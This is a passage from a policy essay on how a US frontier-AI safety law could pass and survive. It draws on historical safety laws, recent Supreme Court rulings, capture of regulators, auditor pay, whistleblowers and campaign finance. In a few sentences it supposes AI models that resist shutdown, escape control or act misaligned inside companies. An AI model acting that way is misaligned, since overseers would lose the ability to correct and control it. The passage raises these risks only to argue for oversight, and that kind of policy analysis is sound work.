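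The 1962 drug law required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, as well as proof that it was safe, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. It also gave the FDA control over drug trials and ended the rule that a drug was approved automatically if the agency didn't object in time. Beier and MacCarthy's plan to treat an AI audit as approved after a deadline would bring back that older rule, under which thalidomide was kept off the US market only because the reviewer was stubborn.

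*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1962 law "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It objects that the law entrenched animal testing, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. The criticism is partly justified, because Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, and testing whether the drug worked would not have revealed that it was dangerous in pregnancy. Congress passed the bill that was ready, and only part of it dealt with what had gone wrong.

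The FDA became one of the strongest regulators in the world. Patients and companies then complained that its caution kept useful drugs from people who needed them. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees in return for review deadlines, which has sped up approvals but made the agency depend on the industry for money.

### Aviation

Much of the early airline industry asked for federal safety rules because people who feared dying in a crash wouldn't buy tickets. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with authority over both civilian and military air traffic. Much of the resistance came from the military, which wanted to control its own flights.

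The rules worked very well. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American airline's passenger jet killed more than one person. The problem was how the FAA checked new aircraft. The agency had long let manufacturers' employees do some of this work, and in 2005 it gave companies such as Boeing more authority over it.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one of two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea. The same thing happened in Ethiopia five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

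*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "regulatory capture" at the FAA as well as mistakes at Boeing. Some Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA raised important problems inside the company but did not properly inform the agency. In an FAA survey, 56% of the staff who certify aircraft thought that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. In 2015, the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases against Boeing for an initial $12 million. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations occurred.

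Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If they were right, the rules were part of the problem.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. By then the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX planes, but in September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to delegate, and probably more of it, because most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, the FAA was weakly captured, since passengers were still far safer with the agency than without it. But weak capture is much less tolerable in an industry that can cause extinction.

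### Tobacco

In January 1964, the U.S. Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. By then, tobacco companies had spent a decade funding research and publicity to make the evidence look uncertain.

Congress passed a law the next year, but it suited the companies fairly well. It required packets to carry the mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and stopped states and federal regulators from demanding anything stronger on the packet. Companies later used the warning in court to argue that smokers had known the risk. The 1965 law is probably the best precedent for what critics of AI preemption fear, a weak national rule that mainly protects the industry from stricter ones.

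The tobacco industry's resistance broke down in the 1990s, when leaked documents showed that executives had privately known nicotine was addictive. States sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The FDA tried in 1996 to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that authority.

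Congress gave the FDA authority to regulate tobacco in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the bill. Its smaller rivals opposed it, complaining that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead. The law does not let the FDA ban cigarettes, and companies have often delayed the agency's rules by suing. A later Surgeon General estimated that smoking killed more than 20 million Americans in the 50 years after the 1964 report.

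### Social media

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenagers feel worse about themselves. The following year, senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would place a duty of care on platforms to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in 2024. But it died in the House, where leaders said it threatened free speech, according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*.

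In June 2026 the House passed its own bill by 267 votes to 117. It would require "reasonable policies" against dangers such as sexual exploitation and drug sales but contains no duty of care (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The same day, Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who wrote KOSA, rejected the House bill as a "pale imitation" of accountability (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously sent KOSA to the floor (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The two chambers do not appear to have settled their differences by early December.

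Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Civil liberties groups worry that platforms afraid of lawsuits would remove useful material about sexuality or healthy eating, and would make everyone prove their age. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed the bill for five years without taking a side, told The Record that the duty of care had caused "all the friction". AI safety bills also use a duty of care. This duty should be easier to define for a model that helps someone make a pathogen than for a video that makes a teenager unhappy, but negotiators may well face the same resistance to open-ended lawsuits.

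Preemption, which also divides Congress over AI, turned out to be negotiable. In June, House members rewrote their bill to let states pass stricter laws, including laws that impose a duty of care. Bereaved parents played a large part in the negotiations. One of them, Maurine Molak, had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times.

In 2025 Congress passed a narrower law, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without a person's consent, including ones made with AI. Courts have also begun to act. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube to a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, and a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July 2026, and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing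 jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The award is small for Meta, which takes in $6 million of revenue in less than 20 minutes, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

### What the successes have in common

Four things seem to help a safety law pass: a highly visible disaster, an industry that is not united against the law, experts who are independent of the industry, and public attention. In each case, the table counts the years from a warning that lawmakers could not easily dismiss, and choosing a different warning would change the count.

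| Law | Time from warning | Visible disaster | Divided industry | Independent experts | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the AEC (1974) | 17 years | No | Nuclear power's supporters also wanted it | Outside scientists and laboratory staff | High by the 1970s |
| Drug amendments (1962) | Less than 1 year | Yes, mostly abroad | No, but companies kept their prices | Kelsey | High |
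| Creation of the FAA (1958) | 2 years | Yes | Airlines largely wanted rules | Government crash investigators | High |
| FDA authority over tobacco (2009) | 45 years | No single event | Yes | The Surgeon General and the FDA | High from the 1990s |
| KOSA | 5 years so far, no law | No single event | Yes, with Microsoft, Snap and X in favor | The Surgeon General, but no regulator | High |

KOSA doesn't fit this pattern well. It had public anger, a split industry and warnings from the Surgeon General, but it still hasn't passed. These conditions may help a law pass, but they don't guarantee it. The two laws that passed within two years both followed a sudden disaster with a clear cause. Tobacco killed far more people, but one at a time and decades after they started smoking.

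The 737 MAX shows that safety regulation can weaken when the public stops paying attention. The FAA had expert staff and decades of success, but few voters noticed when it gave manufacturers more authority in 2005. This fits Culpepper's finding that companies are most likely to get their way on technical questions that voters ignore.

By December 2026, the frontier AI industry was divided, and many experts were critical of the technology. But the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and hardly any voters named AI as the main reason for their vote. That makes AI look more like tobacco or social media than like thalidomide, and makes a law soon seem less likely.

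Five cases are weak evidence, though, especially famous ones. Suppose a historian considers 20 possible causes of success, each present in half of all cases and none with any real effect. On average, at least one will be present in all four successes by chance. Some visible disasters also led to no law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers. The proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed.

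### Laws that wait for a disaster

The drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the creation of the FAA and the reform that followed the 737 MAX crashes all came after people had died. Each time, society survived and could learn from the mistake, which would be impossible after human extinction.

A smaller AI disaster might come first and lead to a law in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a disaster, and a 50% chance that the resulting law is quick and strong enough to prevent extinction. Then waiting for a disaster removes only a quarter of the risk. The chance of a smaller disaster coming first could be higher, since many forecasters expect serious accidents before anything worse. But the chance that the law prevents extinction could easily be lower, because AI could advance a long way in two years, the time Congress took to create the FAA.

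A law written after a disaster may also address the wrong danger. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a pathogen, Congress might respond with strict rules on what models may tell their users. Those rules would do little about a misaligned model inside a company. The 1962 experience suggests that people who want a particular law should have it drafted and agreed on before a disaster, because frightened legislators will probably pass whatever bill is ready.

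### Have near misses or warnings ever been enough?

People can learn from near misses only if they hear about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Within two years the government had set up a confidential system through which pilots report such errors to NASA. California's AI law is closer to the failed arrangement that preceded this system, because it counts most incidents only after someone is hurt.

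The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was a near miss, in which about half of a reactor's core melted but no major release of dangerous radiation followed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures that could grow into severe accidents. It could do this quickly because Congress had already given it power over reactors. Thalidomide was also a near miss for most Americans, and one official had the power to keep the drug off the market. These cases suggest that an existing regulator can act on a near miss, while creating a new one usually takes something worse.

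Scientists have sometimes paused risky research before any accident. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms. The group feared creating bacteria that would spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that grew stricter with the risk. For some experiments they required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

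The National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their federal funding, but private companies followed them only by choice. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone and passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. The NIH loosened the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

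Asilomar shows that an expert warning can lead to a pause and enforceable rules within two years. But it is a poor model for forcing companies to pause and follow rules, because most of the scientists depended on a single public funder and hardly anyone was making money from the technology yet. Frontier AI developers have private investors and products on sale, so losing a federal grant would have little effect on them.

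The effort to protect the ozone layer is more encouraging because it involved a large industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Producers called the theory unproven, but the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0, and governments later agreed to end CFC use almost completely.

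So expert warnings about a global danger have been enough to bring about regulation at least once, even when companies had a lot to lose. But scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from space, while nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to escaping control. Consumers could also do without spray cans fairly easily. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, but chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, whereas it is less clear what an AI company would sell in place of its most capable model.

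The Montreal Protocol also addressed the fear that restraint would help foreign rivals. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had fought further American rules but came to support international limits in 1986. A treaty would bind its competitors too, and DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join, which made staying out less attractive. Export controls on advanced chips could work similarly in an AI treaty, if the United States offered to relax them for countries that accepted the same limits and let inspectors check compliance.

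## What would a law need to withstand the courts and the industry?

The FDA lost 13 years of tobacco regulation because it acted in 1996 without clear authority from Congress. An AI safety law could fail in court the same way, or it could survive and then weaken as companies wear down the people who enforce it.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyzes in detail the legal danger facing two policies: government approval before a developer trains or releases a model, and secrecy rules for dangerous AI research. It concludes that courts could uphold both if Congress drafts them carefully. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The institute describes the analysis in its summary, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise. The analysis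 also predates two important Supreme Court rulings in 2026.

### Clear authority from Congress

For 40 years, when a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency that has reasoned carefully and consistently may still persuade them.

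Suppose a law lets an agency block models that pose an "unreasonable risk", and the agency stops a developer from using one internally to automate its research. A judge would once have asked only whether the agency's reading of the law was reasonable, but would now decide independently whether the law covers internal use. Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating that the law covers internal use and by expressly letting the agency define certain terms, which *Loper Bright* still allows.

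Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to reject a climate plan that would have shifted electricity production away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models would count as a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. They found no agency with the authority to license the models.

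In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, which had raised more than $200 billion, by six votes to three. He had relied on a statute that lets the president "regulate … importation" in an emergency. Lawyers disagree about what the ruling did to the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) calls the doctrine "more tenuous". Crowell & Moring's client note *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) finds that most justices are still willing to use it but disagree about when. Del Terzo's *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026) considers its future far from settled.

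Congress can make this dispute largely irrelevant by naming the powers it wants to grant, such as examining a model during training, restricting its internal use and withdrawing it from sale. The tariff ruling is a bigger problem for officials who improvise, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to tie export controls to the same standards as the new law. They argue that officials would otherwise ignore the law and keep sending letters.

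### Is a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment makes judges especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. Mark and Scher expect the answer to vary:

| What the government restricts | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| A model's weights | Little or none, because they are instructions to a machine |
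| Training algorithms | Some, because engineers read and discuss them |
| Text that people produce with a model | Strong, as the user's own speech |
| A model "speaking" for itself | None so far |
| Research papers | Strong, especially in universities |

The argument for treating weights differently from algorithms is based on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed a government license to publish an encryption program. An appeals court treated the source code, which programmers read, as speech. It did not extend this to object code, which is written for machines, and its ruling is not binding. A model's weights, which are billions of numbers, look more like object code.

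FIRE, a free speech group, argues more broadly in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* that AI is a tool for communication like the printing press or the camera. A judge who agreed might see a blocked release as a limit on the speech of millions of users. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Mark and Scher sensibly advise Congress to write its law as if the First Amendment applied.

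Secrecy rules for research would face the harder test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish secret documents about the Vietnam War because the government had not shown that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher consider the Pentagon Papers test the largest obstacle to classifying AI research. The government has no AI catastrophe to show a judge, whereas the effects of a hydrogen bomb were well known in 1979. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence than anyone had in 2025, but its damage was small and reparable.

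Approval rules have a better chance. Courts accept licensing systems that affect speech if the criteria are clear, decisions are quick, the applicant can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. Critics of the secret federal reviews in 2026 asked for much the same things. But requiring the government to justify a refusal conflicts with the view of many safety advocates that the developer should have to prove its model is safe, as a drug company must. If judges treat a release as speech, officials may have to prove that the model is dangerous. This makes Anthropic's proposal that officials go to court before blocking a model look more reasonable, although the First Amendment allows judges to consider the harm from releasing the model as well as the harm from blocking it.

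The legal standard also depends on what a test measures. A test of whether a model hacks computers or resists being shut down is about conduct, so the government would probably need to show only an important public interest. A rule against giving instructions for making a pathogen is about content, and judges would demand a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think biological weapons fit this precedent well, but that some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract.

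Rules on internal use probably raise fewer free-speech problems, because a company that runs a model on its own computers isn't publishing anything. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that extra barriers to release would do nothing about the risks of internal use and would lengthen the time that only the company has access to a model.

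Mark and Scher see slow rulemaking as the largest obstacle to approval rules. An important rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and then another 90 days in review. That is up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and models can improve a great deal in that time. Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 government survey found that they did so for about a third of federal rules. But judges interpret this exception narrowly, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI regulator explicitly.

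### A regulator the president can fire

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. A statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he did not accuse them of any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 precedent. Presidents can now fire, for any reason, the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

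The Federal Reserve seems to be an exception. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the Court let a Fed governor keep her job while her case continued, the same day it allowed the FTC firing. The Court cited a tradition of protecting central banking from politics. An AI regulator has no such tradition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes issuing binding rules, judging companies and suing them, and a licensing agency would probably do all three.

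Congress therefore can't protect an AI safety commission simply by making its members hard to fire. The law firm Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more from one administration to the next (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The constitutional guarantee of equal protection would also do little for a company that officials single out, because the company would have to show that the officials had no rational basis for treating it differently.

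As further protection, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or a supermajority vote, so that at least one member of the other party has to agree. Either rule can paralyze an agency. The Federal Election Commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four of them to agree. It has often deadlocked, and in 2025 it lost so many members that it could not act.

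The effect of deadlock depends on what the law allows when the agency does nothing. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. If developers need approval to release a model, the president's party can't approve a favored company's model on its own. If developers can release anything the commission hasn't blocked, any two members can prevent it from blocking a dangerous model. A president who opposed regulation could also fire commissioners and leave their seats empty. Developers could then release any model if the law didn't require approval. If it did, the vacancies would stop every new release, which would give the industry a strong reason to want the seats filled.

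Gibson Dunn notes that the Court left open whether its rule applies to bodies that belong to Congress, such as the office that audits federal agencies. Congress could put AI evaluators in such a body. They could examine models and publish their findings, but any order for a company to stop would still have to come from someone in the executive branch.

### Why Congress should want a regulator tougher than itself

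After a law passes, companies can lobby the agency that carries it out. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) uses game theory to work out what kind of agency Congress should want when it expects such lobbying.

In their model, a number measures how strict regulation is. The industry wants 0, Congress wants C and the agency wants A. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry then makes an effort to weaken it. The cost of this effort to the industry is α times the effort squared, and each unit of effort also costs the agency β, in time, stress or legal trouble. The agency expects this and asks for more than it wants. The final strictness of the rule is:

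A − β / 2α

Congress gets what it wants if A is C + β/2α, so it should choose an agency somewhat stricter than itself. Suppose Congress wants a strictness of 6, α is 1 and β is 2:

| Strictness the agency wants | It proposes | Lobbying removes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

An agency that agrees with Congress delivers less regulation than Congress wants, while a slightly tougher one delivers exactly what Congress wants. If lobbying costs the industry half as much, the tougher agency also ends up at 5. If β rises to 14 while α stays at 1, the tougher agency proposes no regulation, so the industry doesn't need to lobby. Low spending on lobbying can therefore be a sign that an agency has already given in.

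This is theory, and it assumes that the industry is united and that lobbying is only pressure, though companies sometimes give regulators useful information. It also leaves out the president, who, after *Slaughter*, has more influence than Congress over how tough an agency is. Congress can still write minimum standards into the statute, make lobbying harder and give the agency the resources to resist it.

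### Who examines the models, and who pays them?

An examiner whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A public authority could instead assign examiners and pay them from a common fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit. In the experiment, other auditors were assigned at random, earned a fixed fee and knew that someone might recheck their work. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

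The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment may not explain the whole result. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to resist control. A developer could still influence assigned examiners by hinting at future jobs, or hide evidence from them. The American precedent is also discouraging. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies that rate certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their own raters. Bills such as Trahan's rely on independent organizations, so much of their effectiveness depends on who picks those organizations.

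Fees can protect a regulator from annual budget fights. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long collected most of its budget from the companies it licenses. But fees are dangerous when a regulator can lose them by being strict. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings banks, which could switch to another regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office in 2007 and was close to collapse within a year. Congress abolished the office in 2010. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory, follow a fixed formula and give developers no choice of regulator. Even then, Congress could cut the funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a consumer finance agency's right to draw its money from the Federal Reserve, and a year later Congress nearly halved the maximum the agency could draw.

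A levy could also pay for better staff. The general federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading AI researcher can earn at a company. Bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already have their own, higher pay scales, but they have still had serious failures. Hiring 200 specialists at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year. If five developers split this equally, each would pay $40 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

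Companies could still outbid the government by offering shares. Staff may also have less job security than before. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the *Slaughter* opinion makes no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents still support them. If specialists lost those protections, an official could fire them for reporting an unwelcome test result.

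### Whistleblowers and the revolving door

Outside examiners see only part of what happens inside a company, so a regulator also needs employees who will talk to it. Since 2010 the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and these awards total more than $2 billion. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where they could often claim a share of the money recovered, and only 14% in other industries.

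This system would not work well for AI with today's small fines. Thirty percent of California's $1 million maximum fine is $300,000, less than some AI researchers earn in a year, so a fixed award would be better. A law would also need to cancel agreements that bar former employees from criticizing a company. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such agreements, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The law would also need to protect people who report a serious danger that breaks no law, because much of what worries AI researchers is still legal.

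Limits on officials moving between agencies and companies address a different problem, which is that officials may do favors for a future employer or sell their contacts after they leave. Federal law already bars some senior officials from lobbying their old agencies for a year or two. Those contacts are valuable. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

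Evidence is mixed on whether officials favor their future employers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had often been tougher in office, perhaps to show off their skill. Former officials can also easily avoid existing limits on lobbying by advising a company's lobbyists instead of lobbying in person.

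A long ban on joining industry after leaving government would be especially harmful in AI, where most of the best jobs are at the companies being regulated. The government could instead require a one-year wait, pay departing specialists during it, and keep new recruits out of decisions about companies whose shares they own.

### Enforcers the president does not control

A president who can fire the head of an agency can also stop it from enforcing the law. Congress can guard against this by letting citizens sue violators, as the Clean Air Act has done since 1970. Environmental groups have often used such laws when federal enforcement was weak. These suits would work less well for existential risk, where plaintiffs would struggle to show a concrete injury. Congress could partly solve this problem by giving people a right to see certain safety reports, since withholding information they are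 entitled to by statute can count as an injury.

State attorneys general are probably better placed to enforce an AI law, because they have their own staff and the president can't fire them. Congress already lets them enforce federal rules on children's online privacy, and an AI law could give them similar power.

But an enforcer friendly to a company can undermine the others. In 1992 an environmental group was about to sue Laidlaw, a waste company, for releasing mercury into a South Carolina river. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first, wrote the state's complaint and settled for $100,000. A judge recognized the tactic and let the group's case continue. An AI law should say that a weak settlement with one enforcer doesn't protect a company from the rest.

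A federal floor sets minimum rules and lets states add stricter ones, which keeps state legislatures involved as well as state prosecutors. American air pollution law has long worked this way for factories. California can also get permission to set stricter rules for cars, which other states may copy, and federal regulators have often followed its lead. But courts and Congress can still weaken this arrangement. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with the aims of federal regulators, although the federal statute expressly preserved such lawsuits. In 2025 Congress canceled California's permission for its strictest car rules. An AI law could reduce the risk from courts by stating that stricter state duties do not conflict with its aims, but it could not stop a later Congress from changing the law.

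### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that governments can ever hire enough engineers or invent good enough tools to keep up with AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They would have private companies do much of the regulating, as follows:

1. The government sets a goal, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make a biological weapon.
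2. It licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve the goal.
3. Every developer must hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and can take a regulator's license away.

Unlike in Dean Ball's plan, developers could not opt out. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, while licensing would keep their standards up. One regulator could hold licenses in several countries, so a developer could satisfy different governments without those governments having to agree on common rules.

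Nobody has tried the full system for AI, but banks already buy software that checks whether they comply with financial rules, and AI developers hire outside groups to test their models. The idea works best when officials can count failures, such as car accidents. That isn't possible with extinction, so they would have to judge the regulators' methods instead. Hadfield and Clark would give this task to a group of experts, so the government would still need some of the people it struggles to hire.

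How regulators are paid also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment schemes in a mathematical model. The first pays a regulator a bounty for each unsafe developer it catches. But developers behave well when they know that a regulator is good, so a good regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues instead propose paying every regulator unless it missed unsafe behavior that it should have found.

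Suppose good testing costs $1 million per developer, bad testing costs nothing and the fee is $2 million. Under the bounty scheme, a good regulator that deters its client from misbehaving loses $1 million, so it is better off testing badly. Under the other scheme, it earns $1 million. A bad regulator's client misbehaves, and the regulator loses its fee if the government finds out. But if the government discovers only 40% of these cases, the bad regulator earns $1.2 million on average, more than the good one. In this example, the scheme works only if the government discovers more than half of the cases, so private regulators can't replace a capable public one.

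Private regulators of AI would also have to answer to a public agency, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that Congress could not let some coal companies set rules for the others. The president could fire the head of that agency.

### Campaign money after *Citizens United*

In Groll and O'Halloran's model, donations can also weaken a law before it reaches an agency. If members of Congress want a strictness of C, and give policy a weight of λ and donations a weight of 1 − λ, they write a standard of λ × C into the law. Members who want a strictness of 6 but weigh policy and donations equally will write a standard of 3.

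The courts leave little room to limit money in elections. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has let Congress limit gifts to candidates but not what people spend independently of them. *Citizens United* extended this freedom to corporations in 2010, and a lower court soon allowed unlimited gifts to groups that spend independently, now known as super PACs. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit on gifts to super PACs in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it the next year.

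Disclosure requirements have stronger legal support, because eight of the nine justices backed them in *Citizens United*. But a bill to reveal the donors behind political nonprofits failed in the Senate in 2022 on a 49–49 vote. Federal law already bars government contractors, including AI companies, from giving to super PACs. The ban doesn't cover their executives and investors, who supplied much of the AI industry's political money in 2026.

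Congress probably has more freedom to limit gifts that don't pay for election campaigns. According to the Campaign Legal Center, the AI industry joined a rush to give millions of dollars for Trump's 2025 inauguration, and federal law doesn't limit such gifts. A limit would give companies one less way to seek influence with a new president, but it would not have stopped the $8 million in ads attacking Alex Bores. An AI law therefore has to work even though the companies it regulates, or their owners, can spend heavily against its supporters.

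### What the safeguards cost

Many of these protections make a regulator more independent but less knowledgeable. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Slaughter* that the idea of agencies led by neutral technical experts had begun to look "quaint", according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. His doubt is partly justified in AI, since many experts have worked for a developer or hope to. But a regulator without them would have to believe whatever companies told it. One compromise is to let people with recent industry experience run the tests and publish the results, while people without industry ties decide whether a model is safe enough.

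Exempting an AI regulator from having to take public comments on its rules would save months, but it would also make private deals with companies easier to hide. The agency could instead put an urgent rule into effect at once and take comments afterwards. The rule would expire if the agency didn't respond to them.

The amount of proof the government needs to halt a single dangerous model could depend on the length of the halt. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage. A ten-day halt that costs the developer $50 million is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.5%, while a permanent ban that costs $5 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. Officials could therefore order a short halt on limited evidence, but they should need much more to extend it.

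The Constitution normally entitles companies to a hearing before they lose a license, but it can allow the government to act first. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food and hold the hearing later. Under a good statute, officials could have taken Anthropic's models off the market as fast as the June 2026 order did, but they would have had to give their reasons the next day and defend them before a judge within a week.
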